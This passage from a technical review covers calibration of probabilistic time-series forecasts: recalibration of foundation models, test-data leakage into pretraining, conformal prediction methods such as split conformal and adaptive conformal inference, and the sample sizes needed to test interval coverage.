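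Although recalibration reduced error on average, maps fitted on past data lowered the horizon-wise error for only 62% of the model and dataset pairs. The models with the largest errors improved the most. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

In one of the successes, Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle contained 77% of the later outcomes before recalibration and 91% after.

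### Why one map cannot correct every hour

Standard recalibration methods fit one map and apply it to all future steps. The study proves that such a map can remove the pooled error entirely if coverage changes continuously with the level, but cannot remove errors that have opposite signs at different steps.

Take one quantile level and H future steps. Let O be the sum of the coverage errors at the steps where coverage is too high, and U the sum of their sizes at the steps where it is too low. The horizon-wise error at this level is (O + U)/H, and the pooled error is |O − U|/H. The difference between them, the horizon gap, is

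2 · min(O, U)/H.

A map can only raise or lower the quantile at all steps together. Raising it never reduces coverage at any step, so O can't shrink, and lowering it never increases coverage, so U can't shrink. The remaining horizon-wise error is therefore at least min(O, U)/H, which is half the horizon gap. Averaging over levels gives the same bound for the full error.

In the earlier two-horizon example, the predicted 90% quantile had 98% coverage one hour ahead and 82% coverage 24 hours ahead. The pooled error is zero and the horizon gap is 0.08, so no single map can bring the horizon-wise error below 0.04. Suppose that using the 95% quantile instead raises coverage to 99% and 90%. The 24-hour coverage is now correct, and the horizon-wise error falls from 0.08 to 0.045. But the pooled error rises from zero to 0.045, so an analyst who looked only at that measure would reject the improvement.

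Recalibration raised the horizon-wise error of Moirai-Small's traffic forecasts on later windows from 0.105 to 0.117. The obvious remedy is to fit a separate recalibration map for each hour of the day. This needs more data, because a year of daily forecasts provides 8,760 hourly outcomes but only 365 for each hour.

Separate hourly maps would still apply the same correction to high and low forecasts. In the pollution and congestion cases, a single map left the difference between high and low forecasts almost unchanged. The study also constructs an example where removing the pooled error makes the conditioned error much worse. A model predicts the same median on two kinds of day, but its coverage is far too high on one and far too low on the other. Any map that corrects the average must replace the median with a lower quantile. Because this quantile differs between the two kinds of day, anyone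 who sees it knows which way the forecast is wrong. Recalibration seldom did this kind of harm in the study's experiments.

### Maps that change over time

A recalibration map fitted once goes out of date if the model's errors drift. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, update the map after every outcome. They replace the forecast distribution function F(y) with τ(F(y)), where τ is an increasing map from the unit interval to itself. The new density is τ′(F(y)) · f(y), so the log score improves by log τ′(u), where u = F(y) is the PIT value.

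This formula also limits what recalibration can achieve. If the PIT values have density π, the best map is their distribution function, and the expected improvement is then

∫ π(u) log π(u) du.

This is zero for a flat histogram. For the narrow demand forecasts in the worked table, with PIT values spread evenly between the listed levels, it is about 0.06. By comparison, the ideal forecaster's log score was 0.35 better than the climatological forecaster's because the ideal forecaster knew μ. Recalibration can make the stated probabilities more accurate, but a single map of this kind can't add information the forecast lacks.

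Wu and Griffin's method updates the map's parameters after each outcome, in the direction that would have improved the latest score. It runs five versions in parallel, from one with fixed parameters to one that adapts quickly, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. An extended method adds a small neural network that computes part of the correction from the shape of the current forecast, so it can respond as soon as the forecast widens, while the basic method has to wait for outcomes.

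In six of seven simulated scenarios, the basic adaptive method scored slightly worse than a static map that was periodically refitted on all past data, losing 0.011 to 0.022 in log score per period. In the seventh, the forecasts alternated between two opposite kinds of error that nearly cancelled over the whole sample, so the static map learned almost no correction and the adaptive method beat it by 0.07 to 0.09. Adaptation also worsened the dependence between successive PIT values in some scenarios, even while their histogram became flatter.

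Wu and Griffin recalibrated weighted combinations of statistical models for monthly exchange rates and quarterly US inflation. The exchange-rate forecasts were already close to calibrated for most of the nine currencies. No recalibration method improved their log score significantly, and some made it significantly worse. The inflation forecasts tended to be too high and failed tests for uniform PIT values, and every method corrected this. A static map with two parameters improved their log score the most, by 0.032, while a static spline with 13 parameters worsened it by 0.045, but neither change was statistically significant. Adaptive maps improved the 95% interval score by up to 9%.

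These results come from one-step forecasts by small statistical models, so they may not carry over to foundation models. They suggest checking for miscalibration before correcting it, and using a simple recalibration map when the record is short.

### Correcting calibration during training

A developer can also aim for calibration while training the network. In a method Dheur and Ben Taieb proposed in 2024, each training step computes the PIT values of a batch of examples, builds a smoothed map τ from them, and scores the network on the likelihood of the recalibrated density, τ′(F(y)) · f(y). The network therefore learns forecasts that will be good after recalibration. They reported that it made predictions more accurate on 57 tabular regression datasets while maintaining calibration.

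A simpler option is to add a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. In an earlier comparison, Dheur and Ben Taieb found that such penalties balanced calibration and sharpness well, but that corrections after training gave better calibration.

Neither experiment used time series, and the 14-model study lists training methods among the areas that still need work. Foundation models pose an additional difficulty because a training batch mixes windows from many unrelated series. Forecasts that are too wide for electricity can offset forecasts that are too narrow for retail sales, so the batch as a whole can look calibrated.

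A user who can't retrain a foundation model still has an advantage over someone who fits a model from scratch. The foundation model needs none of the user's series for training, which frees data for calibration, an effect examined in work cited by *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026).

### Drift

Coverage may change from one year to the next, and average coverage can hide large swings within a single test period. If a model's 80% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in summer and 65% in winter, coverage averages 80% across the two seasons, but an operator who uses the intervals to set reserves would run short more often than planned in winter.

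*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) therefore measures coverage over a rolling window of 100 forecasts and reports the root mean square of its deviations from the target. In the example, this is about 15 percentage points if the changes of season are brief. Even a perfect forecaster should score about 4 points, the standard deviation of coverage over 100 independent forecasts when the target is 80%.

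Neither of the two large calibration studies measures drift in this way, and Adler and colleagues leave that question to future work. The best evidence in the 14-model study is indirect. Recalibration gains are smaller when the recalibration map is fitted to past data.

### Test data in the pretraining collection

A foundation model's pretraining data may overlap with the data used to test it. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the pretraining data includes the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it includes a closely related series, such as readings from another weather sensor on the same days.

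Leakage is hard to detect. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of new datasets, notes that readers can't easily recognise a dataset from its numbers, and that the same data often circulate under different names and versions. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the developers of the original TimesFM appear to have used an hourly traffic dataset for both pretraining and testing. It also cites documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

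Calibration studies can also test models on data that was in their training sets. Adler and colleagues say that, as far as they know, M5 was the only one of their datasets in any model's training data, and only for Moirai 2.0 and YingLong. The 14-model study calls a model zero-shot if nobody fine-tuned it on the test datasets, but such a model could still have been pretrained on them.

Electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, shows how hard it is to measure the effect. A public comparison of foundation models used data from late 2014, which are in the pretraining collection of t0-alpha and many other models. Meyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from late 2024, which t0-alpha can't have been trained on.

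| Mean absolute error, three weeks of history | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha | 144 MW | 380 MW |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 188 MW | 477 MW |
| Repeating the previous day | 331 MW | 615 MW |

The error of t0-alpha rose by a factor of 2.6, but 2024 was also harder to predict, since the error from repeating the previous day nearly doubled. t0-alpha's error rose from 44% to 62% of that baseline's error. Leakage could explain some of this increase, but so could changes in Victoria's electricity use, such as the growth of rooftop solar power. The comparison covers only point forecasts. If leakage reduces a model's errors on a test series, its intervals may not narrow by the same amount, so calibration could look either better or worse.

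A controlled experiment can separate these effects. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* adds copies of series to a model's training data and measures how many copies are needed before the forecasts of those series clearly improve. Leakage had a small effect in this setting, but the paper warns against generalizing from this result and cites another experiment in which a single copy of the test set lowered the test loss.

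Fev-bench uses a different safeguard. Developers declare which test datasets their model trained on, and the benchmark replaces the model's scores on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's. T0-alpha's developers declared eight of the 100 tasks, and the replacement lowered the model's overall skill from 42.9% to 42.2%. The rule depends on developers knowing what is in their training data, and it can't catch related series that nobody has declared.

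Only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be new to it. A user can test the model on such data by storing each forecast when the model issues it and comparing it with the outcome later. The test also covers the series and period that matter to the user, although the record takes time to build up.

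## Conformal prediction for time series

A recalibration map improves coverage on average, but it guarantees nothing about the next forecast. Conformal prediction also learns from past errors, and it guarantees average coverage if those errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. A forecaster's successive errors rarely meet this condition, so much of the research on conformal forecasting is about how much coverage is lost when it fails and how to restore that coverage.

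### Split conformal prediction

The standard algorithm splits the past data in two.

1. Train a model on the earlier part.
2. For each of the n outcomes in the later part, the calibration set, compute a score that is larger when the forecast is worse. The usual score is the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and 1 − α is the target coverage.
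4. Issue an interval that contains every value whose score would be no larger than that. With absolute errors, this is the point forecast plus or minus the k-th smallest error.

Suppose the two largest absolute errors in a model's last 19 noon forecasts were 8.2 and 11.5 GW. For a 90% target, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 8.2 GW. If the point forecast for tomorrow is 50 GW, the interval runs from 41.8 to 58.2 GW.

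The proof uses only the ranks of the errors, so it doesn't depend on the shape of their distribution or the quality of the model. If the 19 past errors and tomorrow's error are exchangeable and no two are equal, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval misses only if tomorrow's error exceeds the 18th smallest past error, which means its rank among all 20 is 19 or 20. Coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%. In general, coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage. However, the 90% is an average over calibration sets, and a particular set of 19 errors can give noticeably more or less coverage.

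The guarantee depends on using exactly this rank. With 20 past errors, an ordinary 90% quantile would be the 18th smallest, which covers the next error with probability 18/21, or 86%. With fewer than nine errors, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, and the only valid 90% interval is the whole real line. In *pyconformal*, Manokhin (2026) audited 13 software packages on independent data, where the guarantee must hold. The basic routines of the main libraries met their target in every test. But two forecasting libraries covered only 63% at a 90% target with their default of two calibration windows, because even the larger of two past errors exceeds the next one only two times in three.

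### Adjusted quantiles and whole distributions

A fixed width of 8.2 GW either side is too wide on quiet days and too narrow on volatile ones. Conformalised quantile regression, which Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022), in *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, adapt to time series, starts from a network's predicted quantiles instead. For a lower quantile l, an upper quantile u and an outcome y, the score is

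max(l − y, y − u).

The score is positive when the outcome falls outside the interval and negative when it falls inside. If the network's 80% interval for tomorrow is 42 to 61 GW, demand of 64 GW would score 3 GW and demand of 57 GW would score −4 GW. With 19 past scores and an 80% target, k is 16, so the method adjusts both ends of the interval by the 16th smallest score. If that score is 2 GW, tomorrow's interval widens to 40–63 GW. If it is −1.5 GW, the interval narrows to 43.5–59.5 GW.

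The rank argument still applies, because it works for any score. The adjustment is the same number of gigawatts every day, so the intervals can vary with the weather or the hour only through the network's quantiles. Jensen and colleagues note that the resulting intervals can be unnecessarily wide. Tuning the network's quantile levels can fix this without invalidating the guarantee. In Manokhin's audit, one method labelled with this name left the network's quantiles almost unchanged, and its intervals covered 58% of observations.

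A conformal predictive distribution uses signed errors and yields every quantile at once. Suppose the lowest of the 19 errors is −7.0 GW and the two highest are 8.2 and 11.5 GW. Adding them to the point forecast of 50 GW gives a 5% quantile of 43 GW, a 90% quantile of 58.2 GW and a 95% quantile of 61.5 GW. Under exchangeability, tomorrow's demand is equally likely to fall in each of the 20 gaps that the 19 values create, including the two open-ended ones. If the analyst draws the PIT value at random from the probability range of the gap where demand falls, as with the randomised PIT, it is exactly uniform, so the forecaster is probabilistically calibrated.

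This distribution shifts with the point forecast but keeps the same shape every day, unless the analyst scales the errors by a predicted spread. It does not specify how the outermost 5% on each side is distributed, so it gives no 99% quantile.

An analyst can keep the changing shape of a network's forecast distribution by using its past PIT values as conformal scores. If the 18th smallest of 19 past PIT values is 0.95, the network's 95% quantile serves as the new 90% quantile. This is isotonic recalibration with the rank corrected for a small sample, and it has the same guarantee if the PIT values are exchangeable.

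### Where time series break the proof

The proof uses exchangeability only once, to give all 20 ranks the same probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) reviews what goes wrong when that step fails.

A trend or a sudden shift makes new errors larger than old ones. Suppose past errors were Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 GW, so that an interval of 8.2 GW either side of the forecast covers 90% of outcomes. If demand then grows until forecasts are 5 GW too low on average, the same interval covers only 73%. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a website whose traffic triples permanently after a viral video. Errors from January to November then contain almost no information about errors in December.

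A change in volatility also moves coverage away from its target, even if the forecasts have no bias. If the calibration errors come from a calm period and their standard deviation then doubles to 10 GW, coverage falls to 59%.

Autocorrelation changes the ranks more subtly. If signed errors are exchangeable, the range from the lowest to the highest of 19 past errors contains the next error 90% of the time. If the errors instead follow a random walk, the next error is the highest of the 20 with a probability of 12.9%, and the lowest equally often, so coverage is only 74%.

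If the model uses recent values as inputs, its errors aren't necessarily exchangeable even when the outcomes are independent, because successive forecasts share some of their inputs.

### Why split conformal often works anyway

In practice, split conformal intervals often have nearly the right coverage on time series. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) explains this with a quantity called the switch coefficient, which measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when two blocks trade places.

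In an example with ten scores numbered in time order, score 10 is the new one. One list consists of scores 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, in that order, and another of scores 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3. Each list omits τ = 5 consecutive scores, but the first ends with the new score and the second with score 3. If scores more than five steps apart are independent and the process is stationary (its behaviour doesn't change over time), the two lists have the same joint distribution. Within these lists, the new score therefore behaves like score 3.

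In general, the switch coefficient for a position k is the total variation distance between two such lists, one ending with the new score and the other with score k. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let Ψ̄(τ) be the average over all n + 1 positions. For n past scores from a model trained on separate data,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + Ψ̄(τ)].

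A longer gap makes the blocks closer to independent but adds τ/(n + 1) to the loss, because it removes τ scores from the comparison. If the scores are exchangeable, no gap is needed and the loss is zero.

If hourly errors are stationary and independent once they are more than 24 hours apart, the loss of coverage with 999 past errors is at most 24/1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. With 19 past errors, the bound is useless. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues depends on the square root of the same ratio, which is 15 percentage points for 999 errors, before constants and logarithms. Barber and Pananjady also prove that no bound based on the same measure of dependence can be much tighter, and that dependence between errors cannot make the intervals much too conservative. If the model was trained on data from just before the calibration set, the bound needs an extra term because the first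 few calibration errors may be unusually small.

The result applies to temporary volatility, provided it fades fast enough relative to the length of the record. Coverage is then nearly right on average, although misses still cluster in volatile periods. The result does not guarantee this coverage after a permanent shift like the viral video, because the new score no longer resembles the old ones, whatever the gap. Stocker and colleagues also identify distribution shift, rather than dependence, as the real problem.

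This robustness doesn't extend to every way of collecting past errors. To avoid setting data aside, an analyst can use the jackknife, which leaves out one point at a time, trains on all the others and records the error at the missing point. Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Leave a Window Out*, tested it on a moving-average process with 200 observations and a nearest-neighbour forecaster. The jackknife's coverage was far below the 90% target and fell further as they added dimensions, while split conformal stayed close to 90%. The model that predicts a missing point has trained on the points just after it, which contain information about the missing point that no real forecast would have. Also leaving out a window of points after the missing one restored coverage in their experiments, with narrower regions than split conformal.

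### Refreshing and weighting the errors

Several methods try to keep the past errors relevant when conditions change.

EnbPI, which Xu and Xie introduced in 2021, trains an ensemble of models on random resamples of the data. For each training point, it averages the forecasts of the models that didn't train on that point and records the error. The interval is the ensemble's forecast plus or minus a quantile of these errors. As outcomes arrive, the newest errors replace the oldest, so the width can follow a change in volatility without retraining. In theory, coverage is approximately correct in large samples if the errors are stationary, the dependence between them fades as they get further apart in time, and the model is reasonably accurate. As Jensen and colleagues point out, the models never change, so after a lasting shift in the data their errors grow and the intervals can become very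 wide. Their method replaces the ensemble's point forecasts with quantiles, so that the width can also vary with the inputs.

A second approach gives recent errors more weight. The half-width of a 90% interval is then the smallest value such that errors up to that size carry at least 90% of the total weight. If weights fall by 1% a day, an error from 69 days ago counts half as much as the newest. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* shows that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of distances, one for each past point, that measure how much the distribution of the data changes when that point is swapped with the new one. Giving less weight to old, dissimilar points therefore tightens the bound. But the new point also counts toward the total, with a weight of 1. If weights fall by 10% a day, the past errors always carry less than 90% of the total weight, so the 90% interval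 is the whole real line.

A rolling window estimates the quantile from only the m most recent forecast errors. Short windows make this estimate noisy, with an error proportional to 1/√m. Lengthening the window adds older errors, which cause a bias proportional to m/T if the distribution changes smoothly over a record of length T. Halkiewicz (2026) proves in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* that the two effects balance when m is proportional to T^(2/3). The error in coverage then shrinks like T^(−1/3), so halving it requires eight times as much history. Because the best window also depends on unknown constants, Halkiewicz recommends trying several windows and keeping the one with the best interval score on held-out data.

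Rolling windows beat the full history in 86% of comparisons on six real series and 93 from the M4 competition, with a median improvement of 12.3% in the interval score. Coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of 90% at short and medium horizons. Halkiewicz also proposes dividing each error by a forecast of volatility before ranking the errors, so that the interval can widen before larger errors occur. If the 90% quantile of the scaled errors is 1.6, the interval extends 4.8 GW either side of the forecast when predicted volatility is 3 GW, and 9.6 GW when it is 6 GW.

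### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the target level instead of the errors. Their method, known as ACI, keeps a working miss rate αₜ and uses it in place of α to choose the quantile of past scores. After each outcome, it applies the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.1 points. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

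The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Whenever the working rate is below 0, the method issues the whole real line, which cannot miss, so the rate rises. Whenever it is above 1, the method issues an empty set, which must miss, so the rate falls. No single step is as large as γ, so the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

αT₊₁ − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses),

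and rearranging,

share of misses − α = (α₁ − αT₊₁)/(Tγ).

Since αT₊₁ lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the absolute value of the right-hand side is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With a step size of 0.01, a starting rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.91/10, or 9.1 percentage points, which is loose for nearly three years of daily forecasts. Coverage can be off by that much only when the intervals are too wide. The share of misses can exceed 10% by at most 0.11/10, or 1.1 points, which happens when the final working rate is at its lowest, −0.01. After 1,000 steps, coverage must therefore lie between 88.9% and 99.1%.

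The proof fails if the software never issues the whole real line as its interval. Keeping the working rate within a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 avoids infinite intervals, which can look like a fault, but it also allows a run of misses to continue indefinitely. Manokhin found two implementations that restrict the rate in this way, with miss rates of up to 14% and 33% at a 10% target. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, withdrew a long-run theorem from their own earlier preprint because it was false for this restricted update.

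Gibbs and Candès tested ACI with a step size of 0.005 on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four of the stocks where a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage over any two years stayed within the range expected if misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time.

With a constant step size, the working rate moves after every outcome, so the intervals keep widening and narrowing even if the data are well behaved and nothing about them changes. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much of this fluctuation is unavoidable. Suppose the share of misses after T steps must be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target for every possible sequence of data. ACI with a constant step satisfies this with β = 1, but a perfect forecaster with independent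 misses does not, because its share of misses approaches the target only at the rate T^(−½). With a 10% target, its number of misses over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of 9.5.

If β is at most ½, the rule allows for ordinary random variation in the number of misses. Gui and colleagues construct an algorithm that satisfies it and, on independent data, deviates from exact coverage at the same rate as split conformal. The algorithm runs split conformal and overrides it only when the number of misses is about to break the rule. If β is above ½, any algorithm that satisfies the rule must sometimes issue an interval that is too wide or too narrow to correct the count. The number of these intervals grows at least as fast as T^β.

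ACI also makes it harder to issue a whole distribution. With a fixed calibration set, a 90% interval always contains the 80% interval. If each level adapts to its own misses, the 80% interval can become wider than the 90% interval. *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* (Li and Rodríguez, 2025) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention doesn't accept epidemic forecasts with this fault. In the paper's experiments, the share of acceptable forecasts from some adaptive methods fell as low as 0%. Li and Rodríguez train a network to predict the quantiles of the scores and penalise it when those quantiles cross.

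### A useless forecaster with the right coverage

A forecaster can achieve exactly 90% coverage after every ten forecasts, on any data, by issuing the whole real line nine times and an empty set the tenth time, because the whole line always contains the outcome and the empty set never does. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a "Trivial Predictor" among its baselines. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) notes that the coverage error of a similar forecaster is at most 1/T. The bound for ACI with the settings above is 91/T, which is weaker than the bound for this useless forecaster.

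A forecaster can reach 90% long-run coverage by predicting the whole line on nine days out of ten and the empty set on the tenth. Requiring 90% coverage at each step, given the past, would rule this out, because anyone who knows the schedule knows that coverage is 100% on nine days and 0% on the tenth. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adopts a goal of this kind because long-run coverage ensures neither reliable coverage at any one time nor informative intervals. But a forecaster can still meet the requirement with useless forecasts by choosing at random each day, predicting the whole line with probability 90% and the empty set with probability 10%. Coverage is then 90% at every step, regardless of the past and the inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses this random construction as its benchmark for guarantees that hold for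 every input.

Judging whether a forecaster is useful therefore requires a condition on interval width or a score that depends on width. A proper score such as the interval score is enough to identify a useless forecaster that issues infinite intervals, since an infinite interval has an infinite score.

For bounded outcomes, *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* uses the pinball loss of the half-width. Suppose that the absolute error is always 10 GW and the forecaster uses a half-width of 20 GW nine times in ten and zero otherwise. The average loss at the 90% level is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 GW per step, whereas a constant half-width of 10 GW has no loss. The total difference, called regret, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a method whose regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly cannot behave this way.

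*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) studies how to keep coverage near the target with an average interval width close to that of the best fixed interval in hindsight. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a sequel to adaptive conformal inference (ACI), uses the pinball loss to bound coverage errors over short periods, under some smoothness conditions.

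ACI's coverage can also be uneven. Opoku and Banahene measured it separately for each hour of the day on household electricity data. With a forecast that repeated the previous day's value, coverage at a typical hour differed from the target by 6.1 percentage points, while chance alone would explain 1.3 points. Giving more weight to past errors from similar hours reduced the gap to 3.2 points. With a better forecasting model, the same change reduced the gap from 5.3 points to 1.7.

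### Coverage of a step and of a path

All these guarantees apply to one outcome at a time, and correct coverage at every hour does not determine how often a whole day's demand stays inside its intervals. An operator who must keep within limits all day needs a band that contains the whole path with 90% probability.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted miss rate by the number of steps. For a 12-month path and a 90% target, each month's interval must have 99.2% coverage. The chance of at least one miss is then at most 12 × 0.83%, or 10%, however the months depend on each other. But the rank rule needs at least 119 past errors for each horizon to give a finite interval at that level, or about ten years of monthly forecasts. The band is also wider than necessary when misses tend to occur together.

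Treating a whole path as one observation avoids this. Suppose an analyst has hourly demand forecasts for 19 past days and records the largest absolute error of each day. By the rank argument, adding and subtracting the 18th smallest of these 19 errors from the next day's forecast gives a band that contains the whole of that day's demand with 90% probability. The days must be exchangeable, but the hours within a day can depend on each other in any way. The band has the same width at every hour, so it helps to divide each error by the typical error for that hour before finding each day's largest.

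Another option is to treat whole series, such as the sales of many similar shops, as the exchangeable units. The coverage guarantee then holds if the shops are exchangeable, even if the months are not. However, a recession that hits all the shops at once would affect the new series but not the calibration errors from earlier years.

### Two comparisons from 2026

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared conformal methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. Every method used an automatically chosen ARIMA model to forecast 12 months ahead and targeted 90% coverage.

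| Method | How it sets the width | Reached 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step split conformal | Separate rolling errors for each horizon | Yes |
| ACI | Working miss rate that adapts | Yes |
| AcMCP | Adaptive quantile plus a forecast of the next error | Yes |
| Global-CP | Errors of other series, with the Bonferroni correction | Yes, for whole paths |
| ARIMA's own intervals | Gaussian formula | Yes |
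| Nixtla-CP | Errors from a few past windows | No |
| EnbPI | Ensemble with refreshed errors | No |
| SPCI | Model that predicts the quantiles of the next error | No, the furthest below |

Multi-step split conformal ranked first on the interval score, followed by ARIMA's Gaussian intervals and then ACI. The differences among the three were statistically significant only with a larger set of series. Sabashvili reports ranks of the interval score but no average widths, so the benchmark doesn't show how much switching methods would narrow a user's intervals in units of sales.

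The Gaussian intervals did well, which suggests that these series were fairly easy. Monthly totals contain few of the sudden shifts that ACI is designed to handle. Nixtla-CP is the conformal option in statsforecast, one of the packages in Manokhin's audit. Its low coverage could be due to too few calibration windows, though Sabashvili doesn't test this. The methods ran with their default settings, which may have hurt EnbPI and SPCI more than the simpler methods.

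Interval width also depends on the target series and the horizon. In an example for New South Wales, *conformalForecast* (2026) reports overall coverage close to 90%, though coverage measured over the latest 100 intervals varied appreciably. AcMCP had the narrowest intervals on average, but split conformal had the best interval score, and the ranking by width changed with the horizon.

A comparison of interval widths is fair only if all methods use the same point forecast. Opoku and Banahene originally reported that their method's intervals were 28% narrower than ACI's for electricity and 42% narrower for temperature, but they had centred their own intervals on the previous hour's value and ACI's on the value 24 hours earlier. When both methods used the same centre, the differences were 0.0% and 0.9%.

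*Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, May 2026) compared a method with no trained weights to DeepNPTS, the neural network that forecasts by reusing past values. To forecast demand at noon tomorrow, the seasonal pool method usually draws about half of its 100 samples from demand at past noons, favouring recent ones. It makes each of the rest by adding a randomly chosen past 24-hour change to today's noon demand. Each method made 380 forecasts across the six datasets that Rangapuram and colleagues used when they introduced DeepNPTS.

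| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | CRPS relative to the median method | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal pools (adaptive version) | 89% | 0.92 | 16 seconds |
| Seasonal NPTS | 91% | 0.96 | 19 seconds |
| NPTS | 95% | 1.43 | 26 seconds |
| DeepNPTS | 66% | 1.26 | 153 minutes |

DeepNPTS's misses came in clusters. In the worst tenth of windows, its 95% intervals contained at most 3% of the outcomes. Its main fault was in the tails, since the two methods were much closer at quantile levels from 10% to 90%, where DeepNPTS had a slightly better average loss.

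Seasonal pools covered 89% of values on average, so they still missed more than twice as often as a 95% interval should. Manokhin claims no coverage guarantee for them, because mixing past values with past changes invalidates the rank argument. The accompanying text puts their coverage at or above 95% on every dataset, which is inconsistent with that average. The paper lists interval width among its measures but gives no widths. The lower CRPS suggests that the extra coverage did not come from very wide intervals, whereas for NPTS it probably did.

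The setup also put DeepNPTS at a disadvantage. Rangapuram and colleagues designed it to learn from many related series, but Manokhin retrained it from scratch on each series separately, with fixed settings and no tuning. The result is good evidence that any such comparison should include a simple seasonal method, but weaker evidence of how well DeepNPTS performs when trained as intended. Seasonal pools, however, sample each hour independently, so they do not produce realistic paths.

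## How much a finite test sample can show

Suppose 90% intervals for electricity demand contain only 85% of outcomes in a test. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) start from this case in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* and ask whether the shortfall indicates miscalibration or could be due to chance. The answer depends on the number of forecasts and on whether misses come in runs.

If the intervals have true coverage c and the n forecasts are independent, the observed coverage has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). With c = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 3 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 85% is 1.7 standard errors below the target. A calibrated forecaster would score 85% or lower in 7% of such tests. A 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 77% to 91%, so the result is compatible with the intended 10% miss rate and also with a rate twice as high.

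An analyst can work out in advance how many forecasts would settle the matter. The usual aim is to detect a true coverage of c₁ instead of c₀ with 80% probability (the power of the test), while wrongly rejecting a calibrated forecaster only 5% of the time. This takes about

n = [(1.96√(c₀(1 − c₀)) + 0.84√(c₁(1 − c₁))) / (c₀ − c₁)]²

independent forecasts. For 85% against 90%, n is about 315. With only 100 forecasts the power is about 40%, so the analyst would usually fail to detect the shortfall. Smaller gaps need far more data. Detecting a true coverage of 88% takes about 1,850 forecasts, or five years of daily ones.

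### When misses come in runs

These figures assume that a miss today doesn't make a miss tomorrow more likely. In practice, a cold spell or a volatile market can cause several in a row. If ρₖ is the correlation between misses k steps apart, the variance of realised coverage in a long test is approximately

(c(1 − c)/n) × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …).

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 for neighbouring steps, 0.36 two steps apart, 0.216 three steps apart, and so on. An interval then has a 64% chance of missing after a miss and a 4% chance after a hit. The correlations add up to 1.5, so the second bracket equals 4. A test with 100 forecasts therefore has an effective sample size of 25, meaning it is as informative as 25 independent forecasts. The standard error doubles to 6 points, and detecting the 5-point shortfall requires about 1,260 forecasts instead of 315.

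Even perfect forecasts produce such runs when they are made several steps ahead, because the periods they cover overlap. If hourly demand follows a random walk with Gaussian changes, and every hour a forecaster issues a correct 90% interval for 24 hours ahead, the second bracket is almost 12. A year of 8,760 forecasts then has an effective sample size of about 750 and a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 0.3 for independent forecasts. Keeping only every 24th forecast leaves 365 independent ones, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so keeping all the forecasts and using the 1.1-point standard error is better.

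Adding more series also helps less than adding the same number of independent outcomes would. If misses in m series on the same day have an average correlation of r, the effective number of series is m/(1 + (m − 1)r). With r = 0.05, 1,000 shops count as about 20 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so a million shops would also count as about 20. The same formula applies to the hours within a forecast window. Ninety daily windows contain 2,160 hourly outcomes, but if misses in different hours of the same day have an average correlation of 0.3, these are equivalent to only about 270 independent outcomes.

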